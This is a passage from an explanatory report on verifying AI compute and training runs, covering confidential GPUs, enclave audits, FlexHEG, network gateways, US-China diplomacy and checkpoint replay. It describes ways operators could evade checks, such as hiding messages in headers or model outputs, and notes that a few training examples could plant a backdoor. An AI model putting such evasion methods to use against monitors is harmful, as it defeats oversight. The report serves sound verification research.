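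Answering requests with a finished model requires less communication, and the slowdown was only 1–3% with well-configured software. It was 30–40% with unmodified software, mainly because the software waited for encrypted transfers that it could have run in the background. In Nvidia's own tests on the newer B300, protection reduced throughput by 1.0–7.5%, depending on the load.

A 13% slowdown would lengthen the 68-day training run in the earlier example by about nine days. But that assumes communication between servers adds no further delay, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. There is reason to expect a delay, because large clusters normally let network cards read GPU memory directly, and confidential mode on these systems blocks this. The data has to pass through the CPU instead, over an encrypted path that carried about 10 gigabytes per second in their tests, while a modern network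 card can handle up to 100. A new standard for connecting devices securely should remove the detour once both the GPU and the network card support it.

### An audit inside an enclave

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a complete audit on top of attestation. The audit tested finished models, but an auditor of training would face much the same problem. The developer doesn't want to hand over its model, the auditor doesn't want to reveal its test questions, and the public wants to know that the published score belongs to the model people are using.

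In this system, a trusted execution environment (TEE) starts from a public software image, creates a new key pair, and attests to the image and the public key. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation, then encrypt their files so that only the TEE can open them. The software inside the TEE runs the auditor's tests on the model and produces a score. It then signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the test questions, and publishes the statement in a public log. When a user later sends the model a question, another TEE checks the model's hash against the log and signs a statement linking the answer to the audited model.

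The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a CPU-based TEE. The researchers compressed the model to 4-bit numbers so that it would fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on ordinary CPUs and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
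|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but its own prices show that this is the ratio for a CPU without an enclave.) Most of the gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. With the same four cores, the enclave was 10% slower than an unprotected machine, but it cost more than twice as much because it needed a larger rented server. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to about five times. The later measurements on the B200 suggest that the overhead could be much smaller than that.

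Even with faster hardware, other limits would remain. Users have to trust Amazon, which makes the TEE. The researchers suggest running the same audit on several companies' TEEs so that each user can choose which to trust, but then a flaw in any one could leak the model or the questions. A compressed model's score also may not hold for the full model.

### Extending the record to training

The same method can tie a trained model to its origins. The signed statement would link hashes of the initial weights, data and code to a hash of the final weights, instead of reporting a score. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work on such records by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine loads at the start. They also sign a temporary key, which signs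 any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can then check what went into the model. Those logs would reveal a lot about the developer's business, so Petrie and Aarne would eventually like software inside the TEE to check them and release only a certificate that the run passed.

Two other designs do not need a protected GPU. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), ordinary accelerators adjust an existing model at full speed while recording commitments to their work. A CPU-based TEE later repeats a sample of that work. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) has a TEE hold the model and check a sample of the calculations it sends to an untrusted GPU. These methods suit older chips, but the TEE's checks have to distinguish small, harmless numerical differences from cheating.

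### A second processor that watches the first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would add hardware for auditing, mainly a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. FlexHEG could certify, for example, that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*).

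The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne favour placing it in the path of all data entering or leaving the accelerator, a position they call an interlock. There it can detect which chips are exchanging data and encrypt what they send, even if nobody trusts the accelerator. It can also repeat a small part of the accelerator's calculations. Matching one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell chip would take only about 1/192 of that chip's computing power. Because the guarantee processor is much simpler than the accelerator, its makers could publish the whole design, and inspectors could check randomly chosen guarantee processors against it.

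The secure enclosure surrounds both processors. The simpler kind shows signs of tampering that an inspector can find later. The stronger kind uses sensors, such as a fine electrical mesh in the walls, to detect a break-in and erase the secret keys. It could also destroy the accelerator, for example with a surge of voltage. Cooling is difficult because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out without letting tools in. Similar enclosures already protect specialised cryptographic processors, and nobody has publicly broken the best products now on sale. Petrie and Aarne nonetheless think a state could probably defeat them, at an unknown cost per device.

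### Counting shared work once

Adding up FLOP across a cluster is hard because chips constantly use one another's results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chips B and C. B performs another 1,000 operations and C another 500. Both send their results to D, which performs 300 and produces the final output. The true total is 3,800 operations.

Now suppose each chip sends a single running total with its data. B reports 3,000 and C reports 2,500. D adds these to its own 300 and gets 5,800, which counts A's 2,000 operations twice because they are included in the totals from both B and C.

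Petrie and Aarne solve this by sending a log with a separate entry for each chip:

| Chip | Its own operations | Running total | Log that it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 3,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| C | 500 | 2,500 | A: 2,000; C: 500 |
| D | 300 | 5,800 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000; C: 500; D: 300 |

D receives A's entry twice but keeps only one copy, and its log totals 3,800. If two logs give different figures for the same chip, the receiver keeps the higher one, which must be more recent.

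In real training the error would grow quickly, because chips exchange results at every step. If two chips each did one unit of work per step and then added the other's running total to their own, each would report 2,046 units after ten steps, although together they had done only 20.

The full procedure begins with turning every accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. Each interlock then gives itself a new identifier and sets its count to zero. From then on, all data leaving an accelerator carries the log, and the finished model leaves the cluster with a signed copy of the log as a receipt. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

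The initial weights also need a log of the computation used to produce them. Otherwise an operator could train a model for a while, export it, and bring it back as the starting point of a "new" run with a count of zero. If the weights come with a log, the interlock can merge it with the new one. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor examine any data without a log, or that the system block it until it reaches a certain age. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, an operator would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by chaining runs.

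The log counts all the work that could have influenced the model, so its total can exceed the developer's own figure. If a chip did unrelated work after its restart and then joined the training run, the log includes both. The log can also miss some work, such as failed attempts at producing training data that the chip never sent on. More seriously, the scheme assumes that each interlock can count its own accelerator's operations, and any errors in that count carry over into the log even if the logging itself works perfectly. Petrie and Aarne suggest counting operations with performance counters, inspection of the code or power readings. Nvidia disables performance counters in confidential mode, and the previous section showed how imprecise power readings can be.

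### How long would it take?

Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 hardware mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. It rates commercial attestation as near-term. On-chip FLOP counting, FlexHEG, and attestation strong enough to withstand a hostile state require research and development.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip counting, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 to 4 years to add FlexHEG to the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for those chips to displace older ones at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer began work at the end of 2026, the two estimates together would give a completion date between 2030 and 2034. Aarne helped write both,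 so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. Even by their most optimistic estimate, counted from their April 2025 report, built-in hardware would be at least a year late, so they also considered faster routes. A manufacturer could update the firmware on chips already in use, or an outside company could replace the network card in each server with one that acts as an interlock. The replacement card would need less help from the chipmaker, but it would be easier for an attacker to disconnect than a processor built into the chip.

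### What if an operator attests only some machines?

An operator can attest the machines it wants the auditor to see and use others for work it wants to hide. Petrie and Aarne accept this objection for software trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE makes it harder to falsify a record, but a developer can still run other software that leaves no record.

An operator can leave some of its chips unattested. This hardly matters to a client who only wants to know how a provider trained a particular model, but a regulator needs to combine attestation with compute accounting, so that any chip-hours without an attestation count as unconfirmed. If the operator of the 16,384-chip cluster attests only 15,000 of its chips, the other 1,384 account for about 8% of the chip-hours and could perform 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 68 days at 40% utilisation.

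A similar gap arises because attestation usually happens only once, at start-up, so an operator could attest a machine and later restart it with other software. Nvidia's design offers a way to detect this. A GPU in confidential mode belongs to one virtual machine at a time, and its encryption keys disappear if it resets. The approved program could create a signing key at start-up, keep it in protected memory, and use it to answer challenges the auditor sent at random times, but only while its original encrypted link to the GPU stayed open. Each valid answer would show that the GPU had been working for the approved program since the previous answer, provided nobody had broken the TEE.

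A government could also make attestation compulsory. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would stop a chip from working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed its permission. Renewal could depend on evidence of how the operator had used the chip. Ansari describes a similar plan in which an expired licence would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance, but expects countries that import chips to resist giving anyone else this power. Chips already in use without such firmware could keep running without a licence, and neither licences nor attestation would reveal a chip missing from the auditor's register.

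## How can rivals verify compute without trusting each other's chips?

An attestation is only as reliable as the people who designed the chip, built it, hold its keys and house it. Rival governments are unlikely to trust all of these people, so researchers have begun to design checks in which each side relies only on equipment it trusts.

### Four parties to trust

An auditor who accepts an attestation is trusting four parties:

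- the designer, who could leave a hidden weakness in the chip;
- the factory, which could alter the design or substitute a different part;
- the key holder, normally the chipmaker, which could certify a fake chip or hand its keys to a government;
- the owner, who has the machine to itself and plenty of time to work on it.

The problem of trust depends on who is auditing whom. If a Chinese auditor checks an American data centre full of Nvidia chips, Nvidia has designed the chips and certifies their keys, another American company owns them, and both companies have to obey American law. Only the factory, owned by Taiwan's TSMC, is outside American control. An American auditor checking the same chips in a Chinese data centre may trust Nvidia, but the operator being audited controls the building, and researchers with physical access have defeated the protections of some trusted execution environments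 (TEEs). If the operator uses Chinese chips instead, the American auditor may not trust the chips' designer, key certifier, owner or factory.

Defenders of attestation reply that the two sides could guard the machines together, with cameras, sensors and staff from both countries. They could also put the machines in enclosures that show signs of tampering. Cankaya considers seals and enclosures useful but doubts that they will give full assurance against a highly capable state any time soon, if ever, and would therefore keep the guards too.

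The chipmaker can also revoke the key of a chip that someone has broken into, so that auditors reject the chip's reports. But someone has to detect the break-in first, and an operator that has copied a key has good reason to hide the break-in. Revocation also lets the chipmaker disqualify machines that haven't been tampered with, and a rival state may not want an American company to have that power.

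Independent checks can reduce the reliance on keys. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising a GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of by a stored key that a thief could extract. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. Another option is to use sensors outside the chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, suggests that their measurements would withstand some kinds of manipulation better than a chip's own reports. It concludes that attestation alone would probably not be enough in a data centre that a hostile state controls.

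Guards and seals protect a chip after it arrives. They do nothing about a weakness that the designer or the factory built in.

### Could both sides trust the same chip?

One solution would be a chip simple enough for both sides to inspect. FlexHEG's designers hope their guarantee processor could be such a chip. Cankaya is much more pessimistic and recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build general-purpose processors or AI accelerators that two rival states can both trust.

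A dishonest chip factory can hide its changes very well. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits or altering the layout. The change would be hard to find even with an electron microscope. A reader of Cankaya's draft replied that testing the chip's random numbers would have exposed that particular attack. That may be true, but an inspector has to anticipate every attack. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture that gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

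The other part comes from nuclear arms control, where negotiators faced a similar problem. A radiation detector can help an inspector confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the detailed readings would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the readings, analyses them in isolation and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. The owner must be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that it doesn't show a pass regardless of the readings.

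Researchers have built electronic devices designed for rivals to trust. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect completely. TRIS used custom hardware to perform a single operation on a compressed radiation reading. But according to Cankaya, three decades of work on mutually trusted electronics produced nothing more complex than extremely minimal chips. Cankaya also quotes a review of the field that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

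CIVET and TRIS suggest that two sides can jointly examine a very simple device with one fixed task, so this history does not show that mutually trusted electronics are impossible. But an AI auditor needs a far more complicated device, one that can rerun large parts of a modern model and use software that changes as the rules change. The nuclear record offers no example of two rivals trusting a machine like that. One caveat is that Cankaya is arguing for an alternative. FlexHEG's guarantee processor is much simpler than an accelerator but much more complex than TRIS.

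### An audit with three computers

Cankaya's working paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in June 2026, proposes an alternative in which both sides have to trust only simple optical parts that they can examine under a microscope. Each side brings its own computers for everything else, and the computers check one another.

The most important optical part is a fibre splitter. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. It contains no electronics that could hide a malicious program. If the auditor's device sends a message through a splitter, the operator automatically gets a copy.

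The first half of the process records evidence all the time:

1. The operator isolates a group of servers so that all their traffic with the outside world passes through network taps.
2. Each tap hashes the traffic without interpreting it and sends the hashes to the auditor.
3. A splitter gives the operator the same hashes. The operator calculates them again from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
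4. The operator keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what it claims each stretch of traffic was.

The second half examines a small random sample, possibly much later:

5. The auditor chooses some hashes at random and sends its choice over a link that carries light in one direction only.
6. The operator copies the matching traffic into an evaluation room inside its own data centre, along with the details needed to repeat the work.
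7. At least three separate computers receive this data. The operator trusts one, the auditor trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each checks the data against the hashes and the manifest, repeats the computation, and tests whether it obeyed the rules.
8. The computers compare their conclusions. If they all agree, the result leaves the room through another splitter, so both sides see exactly the same message.

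If the computers find no violation, the message may contain only the hashes that the auditor chose. The auditor never sees the model, the training data or the customers' requests. If the computers find a violation, the message can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

Repeating the work requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Each side therefore connects an AI chip to a small computer that it trusts. The small computer gives the chip the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so even a sabotaged chip has to do the calculation correctly to produce a match.

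Requiring the computers to agree protects the operator, because the auditor's computer can't release secrets by itself. But it also lets the operator's computer block a finding of guilt, so the design treats any disagreement as grounds for an investigation. The auditor's computer could still leak one bit of information by disagreeing on purpose. Cankaya would have the two sides agree in advance on how many such disagreements to tolerate.

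Each side in this arrangement still needs a computer that it trusts. Cankaya counts a chip as trustworthy only if the country relying on it made and assembled it at home, which is difficult for a country without a chip industry. The three computers also have to differ enough that one flaw doesn't affect them all.

Training is harder to check this way than inference. For inference, the isolated group can be as small as a few hundred accelerators, and the taps mostly record ordinary text. A training run may need a perimeter around the entire cluster, or taps on the much faster links between its chips. If the run is spread over several data centres, the auditor could treat each as a separate isolated group and sample the fibres between them at random. In reply to readers' questions, Cankaya suggested starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are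 ready. The design would therefore initially be better at showing what a deployed model was doing than at confirming how much compute went into training it.

### A network tap that neither side has to trust

The operator could hide messages in the traffic that passes through a tap, and the auditor could build a tap that secretly sends out the operator's data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* (Cankaya et al.) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" meant to prevent both.

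The operator could hide messages in the headers, the labels a network uses to deliver each packet of data. Some header fields contain numbers that must be unpredictable, because an attacker who could guess them might hijack the connection. An encrypted message also looks like a random number, so the operator could put one there unnoticed. The gateway therefore overwrites these fields with new random numbers, but whoever chooses those numbers could hide a message in them.

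The solution is a coin flip between two devices, one from each side:

1. Each device picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it.
2. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers.
3. They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ.

If the operator's device picks 1011 and the auditor's picks 0110, the result is 1101. Neither device can steer the result, because each had to commit to its number before receiving the other's. The result is random even if only one device generated its number randomly. Both devices then monitor the outgoing traffic through splitters to confirm that the gateway used the agreed numbers.

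The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't encode messages in the gaps between them. Similarly, the auditor supplies the processor that calculates its hashes, but the operator supplies a second device that controls when they are sent. Splitters let the operator check the hashes and let the auditor check that the operator's device didn't change them, so the two sides don't need a processor they both trust.

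### What could still get out

The gateway tries to stop the operator from getting the results of hidden work out of the building, but it doesn't stop that work from running. The reasoning is that a secret model is of little use if it can't leave. The design's success therefore depends on how much information can still leak.

The largest leak is in the model's own answers. An auditor that tolerates small differences between honest reruns leaves room for a hidden message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* puts that room at about 0.1 bits per token. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second:

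200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak out in 2.3 days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is busy and the operator controls every answer, but the rate is still far too high for a treaty meant to contain secret models. Exact replay, in which the auditor reproduces the original result bit for bit, could prevent most of this leakage.

Other leaks are much smaller. For example, an operator could fake hardware failures and encode data in the points where answers break off. The paper's estimate, based on failure rates from Meta's training of Llama 3, is about 96 failures a day in a data centre of this size. Each could carry up to 13 bits, so together they could leak about 1,250 bits a day, or roughly 150 letters of text, which is too little to smuggle out a model.

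But some valuable results are short. An operator that secretly tested eight training methods would need only three bits to report which worked best. The paper acknowledges this risk and leaves it to other checks, such as accounting for the chips' time. The paper also sets no limit on hidden messages going into the data centre, so the gateway would not stop an operator from sending a hidden model back in after a memory wipe.

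*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* addresses the same problem by measuring how well an approved computation predicts each output. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can carry. In this design too, neither side has to trust the other's hardware. Both designs assume that data can leave only through the monitored cable, so someone would have to guard against signals sent by radio or through the power lines.

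### What exists so far

Most of the individual parts exist, but nobody has yet demonstrated the whole system.

| Part | Progress |
|---|---|
| Fibre splitters and traffic recorders | On sale; the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 recording devices in Frankfurt |
| Device that cleans packet headers | Researchers at Rice University built one from a programmable switch; no version yet in fixed circuits |
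| Fast hashing in simple circuits | Research designs, but no commercial product that Cankaya knows of |
| Complete gateway | A design and a software simulation |
| Evaluation room with three computers | On paper only |
| Memory wipes, as an extra check | Early tests by Amodo Design |
| Cheap shielding against radio and power-line signals | Expensive versions protect secret facilities; nobody has shown one suitable for large numbers of data centres |

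The gateway simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. The Rice University device has already handled links of that speed, so the simulation's simple software probably explains the gap more than any basic obstacle does. The lack of attacks on a working version is a harder problem. Cankaya wants specialists to attempt them, and *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account that Cankaya reviewed, says many parts still need extensive work.

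The design is also changing quickly. The author has already called version 0.2 of the working paper outdated, because zero-knowledge proofs, which could replace the evaluation room, turned out to be closer to practical use than the paper assumed. Some ways of gathering evidence that would be less intrusive than network taps also looked promising. If both ideas work, they could replace the two most cumbersome parts of the system.

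### Six layers, three of them human

Cankaya's system covers only the data centres the auditor knows about. When a reader pointed out that a government and its companies could build secret ones, Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but left it outside the design. The six layers that Baker and colleagues propose have a wider scope, partly because three of them rely on people.

The technical layers are network taps, sensors such as power meters, and security features in the chips. Baker and colleagues' network layer resembles Cankaya's, but it uses devices both sides have vetted and small computer clusters both can secure. Cankaya replaces that shared trust with separate computers that must agree. Baker and colleagues think the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

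The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They need little new technology, and they can reveal both secret data centres and false records in known ones. A government can use its intelligence agencies without the other side's permission, though it may struggle to convince third countries of its findings. The main weakness of whistleblowing and interviews is that they depend on the people involved. If a small, loyal team runs the secret project, there may be no whistleblower, and its members may lie well in interviews.

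Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, and this matters a great deal. Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of catching a particular violation. If all six are fully independent, the chance that at least one catches it is:

1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88%

If a loyal team defeats all three human layers together, so that they work no better than one, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. The 30% is only an illustration, as nobody has measured these rates for AI. But the example shows why a new layer helps less when it shares a weakness with an existing one.

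Baker and colleagues think the human layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but they expect that operators could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely heavily on the human layers, and the technical layers would take on more of the verification as they improved.

### More assurance, fewer secrets

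Better technology doesn't settle how much inspection a country will accept. When the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, uses the dispute as a warning for AI. Inspections were valuable because instruments could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

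Negotiators of an AI agreement could have a similar argument over the number of random checks. If 0.1% of an operator's records are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding at least one of them, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. But every check brings more secret data into the evaluation room, where a flaw could expose it.

The article proposes a design requirement called filterability. An inspection system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else the inspector might learn, and the inspected side should be able to confirm what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Cankaya's evaluation room is an attempt at this. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, expresses optimism that this separation is possible, because cryptographers have spent decades developing ways to compute on private data without revealing it. War on the Rocks treats it as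 a conjecture that the separation could be achieved against a hostile state.

Even a narrow report can reveal more than intended. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computers are. Combined with satellite pictures, hiring records and electricity use, the reports might reveal when the next model is due. Cankaya's system has this problem too, because the number of hashes grows with traffic. Counting them could show how busy a data centre is unless the operator pads its traffic with meaningless data.

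Advances in AI analysis would help an auditor find a hidden training run, but they would also help the auditor work out secrets from harmless-looking records. Cankaya counts it as an advantage that an auditor can recheck old records with better software, since a cheat can't know what future software will detect. But honest operators would have to store years of sensitive data without knowing what future software could reveal from it.

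### What China and the United States might accept

Neither the US nor China has agreed to anything like these inspections in talks so far. Chinese officials announced a dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of a May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, but the US initially issued no parallel statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was established and that the US had proposed a system for reporting dangerous AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The two presidents then agreed to create a reporting channel, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Such a channel depends on each government reporting honestly about itself.

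Chinese objections centre on containment. A social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to hold back the country's technology, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). In July, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but he also objected to stretching the idea of national security too far. American export controls on chips give Chinese officials reason to worry that an inspection system relying on American hardware could become another means of control.

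American officials also have doubts. In 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer he didn't know whether pausing dangerous AI development would be wise, because China might not pause too. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, which China denied. American developers have shown more interest in verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

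The kind of agreement may matter as much as the method of checking it. War on the Rocks considers a deal in which each side would declare its large training runs in advance and allow monitoring, with no limit on their size. It suggests that the trailing country might welcome the warning, but that a leader that expected to stay ahead would have little reason to join. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, is more doubtful about the trailing country. Kimmel thinks China is trying to catch up in nuclear weapons before it negotiates limits, and may do the same with AI. Both views could be right if China would accept advance warning but reject a cap that kept it in second place.

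Technical checks have some support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong favours tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that outsiders can check. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, although independent evaluators have no right to stay inside a laboratory while it trains a model. The US government has less power over its own developers in one respect, since no federal law requires them to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. It might need new legislation before it could promise China access to their records.

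Shih, Song and colleagues take a more practical approach in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper for the Safe AI Forum whose authors include Chinese and Western scholars. They treat checks based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary. They call for research on verification that both countries can trust and say officials and companies would need to help test any arrangement. The gateway device could be a suitable joint project. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The two countries could test the device on a single server with a public model, so neither would have to reveal secrets.

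## Can an auditor check training by repeating part of it?

Compute accounting depends on confirming the work an operator declares, usually by repeating a sample of it. For a finished model this is fairly simple, because the auditor can give the model the same question and compare the answers. Training is harder to check because a large run takes months and each step starts from the result of the one before. If an auditor had to repeat 899,999 steps to check step 900,000, checking a sample would take nearly as much computation as the whole run. The auditor can avoid this by starting from a saved copy of the model.

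### Starting in the middle

A training step takes the current state of the run and a batch of training data, and produces a new state:

next state = f(current state, batch)

Here f is the training program. The state is everything the program carries from one step to the next, including the weights, the position of any random number generator, and the running averages of past corrections kept by the optimizer (the part of the program that updates the weights). Two runs that reach the same state and then read the same batches will continue in the same way, even if their earlier steps differed. An auditor who has the state at step 899,900 and the next 100 batches can therefore repeat the work up to step 900,000 without repeating any earlier steps.

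A saved state is a checkpoint. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme in which scientists check one another's training runs, turns checkpoints into an audit:

1. The operator divides the run into segments with the same number of steps. For each segment, it records the checkpoint at the start, the list of batches, and the weights at the end.
2. After each full pass through the training data, it combines the new checkpoints in a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
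3. A random draw picks the segments to check. The randomness comes from something that doesn't exist until after the operator has committed, such as the next block of a blockchain, so the operator can't predict the draw.
4. The operator hands over the chosen segments, with the hashes that link them to the root.
5. The auditor loads each starting checkpoint, repeats the steps, and compares its final weights with the committed ones. Honest reruns can differ slightly, so *SciCheck* measures the gap relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

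The operator can also commit to the order of the data before training begins. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained so that outsiders could audit it. A single random seed determines which source supplies the next document and the order in which the program reads the files and the documents inside them. Anyone with the seed and the data files can reconstruct every batch, so the operator can't claim a different order later.

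### Segments nobody checks

A successful check proves only that the committed starting state leads to the committed ending state, not that the starting state came from honest training.

Segments cover a whole run only if each one starts where the previous one ended. In *OVIG* (2026), the operator commits to one sequence of states, and each state is both the end of one segment and the start of the next. If the initial state is correct and every segment passes, the final model must be correct. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) had already made this argument. It also described checking only some of the segments and accepting less assurance, a compromise that most later schemes adopt.

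Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the auditor checks 300 of them at random. If the operator replaced the model with a different one during a single segment, then trained the replacement honestly to the end, the auditor would have a 97% chance of missing the swap.

Random sampling is much better at testing how much training took place than at testing exactly what went into it. An operator that wants to free 10% of its chip time for secret work must falsify the records of about 1,000 segments, and 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of hitting at least one. But Donaghy and colleagues point out that an operator may need only a few pieces of training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Those pieces could fit in a single segment, which 30 random checks would probably miss.

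### Proof-of-learning and its successor

Jia and colleagues proposed the best-known early version, proof-of-learning, in 2021. The operator stored the model's weights at frequent intervals. According to *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (2025), a trusted third party could recompute individual training steps. The third party compared its weights with the stored ones and accepted small differences. The method assumed that an operator could not produce a convincing series of weights without doing the training.

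That assumption was wrong. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* cites several later papers showing that an operator could pass the check without training honestly, partly by exploiting the small differences it allowed.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a method that also uses a record of the training data and saved copies of the model, but looks for traces of learning instead of relying only on reruns. A model tends to do unusually well for a while on text it has just seen, so an auditor can test whether each saved copy does best on the data that the operator says came just before it.

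This method resists several of the known attacks on proof-of-learning. It assumes that models overfit recent data in this way, which *Optimistic Verifiable Training* says may not always be true, and it works only for supervised learning, in which the training data supplies the right answers. It can also miss undeclared data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, explain that a model can show all the expected traces of the declared data and still have learned from other data. Repeating a training step can reveal the extra data, because that data would change the resulting weights, but only if the comparison is precise enough to detect the difference.

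### The verification game

An auditor who finds a mismatch still has to convince other people, who may suspect that the auditor made a mistake or is lying. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* describes an auditor who retrains a model for a client who distrusts the operator (here called the "trainer"). To settle disputes, it adapts a "verification game" that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for blockchains. The game adds a judge, who can do only a small amount of computing but can penalise either the trainer or the auditor.

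The trainer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree of their checkpoints. If the two roots match, the runs were identical and the check ends. If the roots don't match, the two sides use the trees to find the first checkpoint that differs.

Take a run with 1,048,576 checkpoints, one for each step, and suppose that the two sides first disagree at checkpoint 700,000. They start by comparing one hash that covers the first half of the run. It matches, so the disagreement must begin in the second half. They split that half in two, compare the hash of its earlier part, and continue:

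| Round | Checkpoints compared | Result | Checkpoints left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 524,288 | match | 524,288 |
| 2 | 524,289 to 786,432 | differ | 262,144 |
| 3 | 524,289 to 655,360 | match | 131,072 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | a single checkpoint | | 1 |

Each round halves the search, so twenty rounds are enough for up to 2^20, or 1,048,576, checkpoints. The two sides now agree about checkpoint 699,999 and disagree about checkpoint 700,000. The judge runs one step from the state they agree on, using the declared batch, and checks whose hash matches the result. A trainer that refuses to reveal a hash in time loses the dispute.

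For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one step out of a million would take about 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP. A server with eight H100s could do that in a little over three hours at 40% utilisation, plus extra time to move the model's state in and out of memory, since it wouldn't all fit at once. Verde, a protocol from Gensyn, a company building a network for machine learning on many people's computers, narrows the dispute further. It finds the first disputed step, then the first disputed operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. The referees recompute only that operation.

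The client can hire several auditors, and the game protects the client if at least one of them is honest. The two sides' results must match bit for bit, so if their chips round numbers differently, the search will end at a harmless rounding error. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* removed these rounding differences for models of up to 117 million parameters, less than 1/3,000 the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

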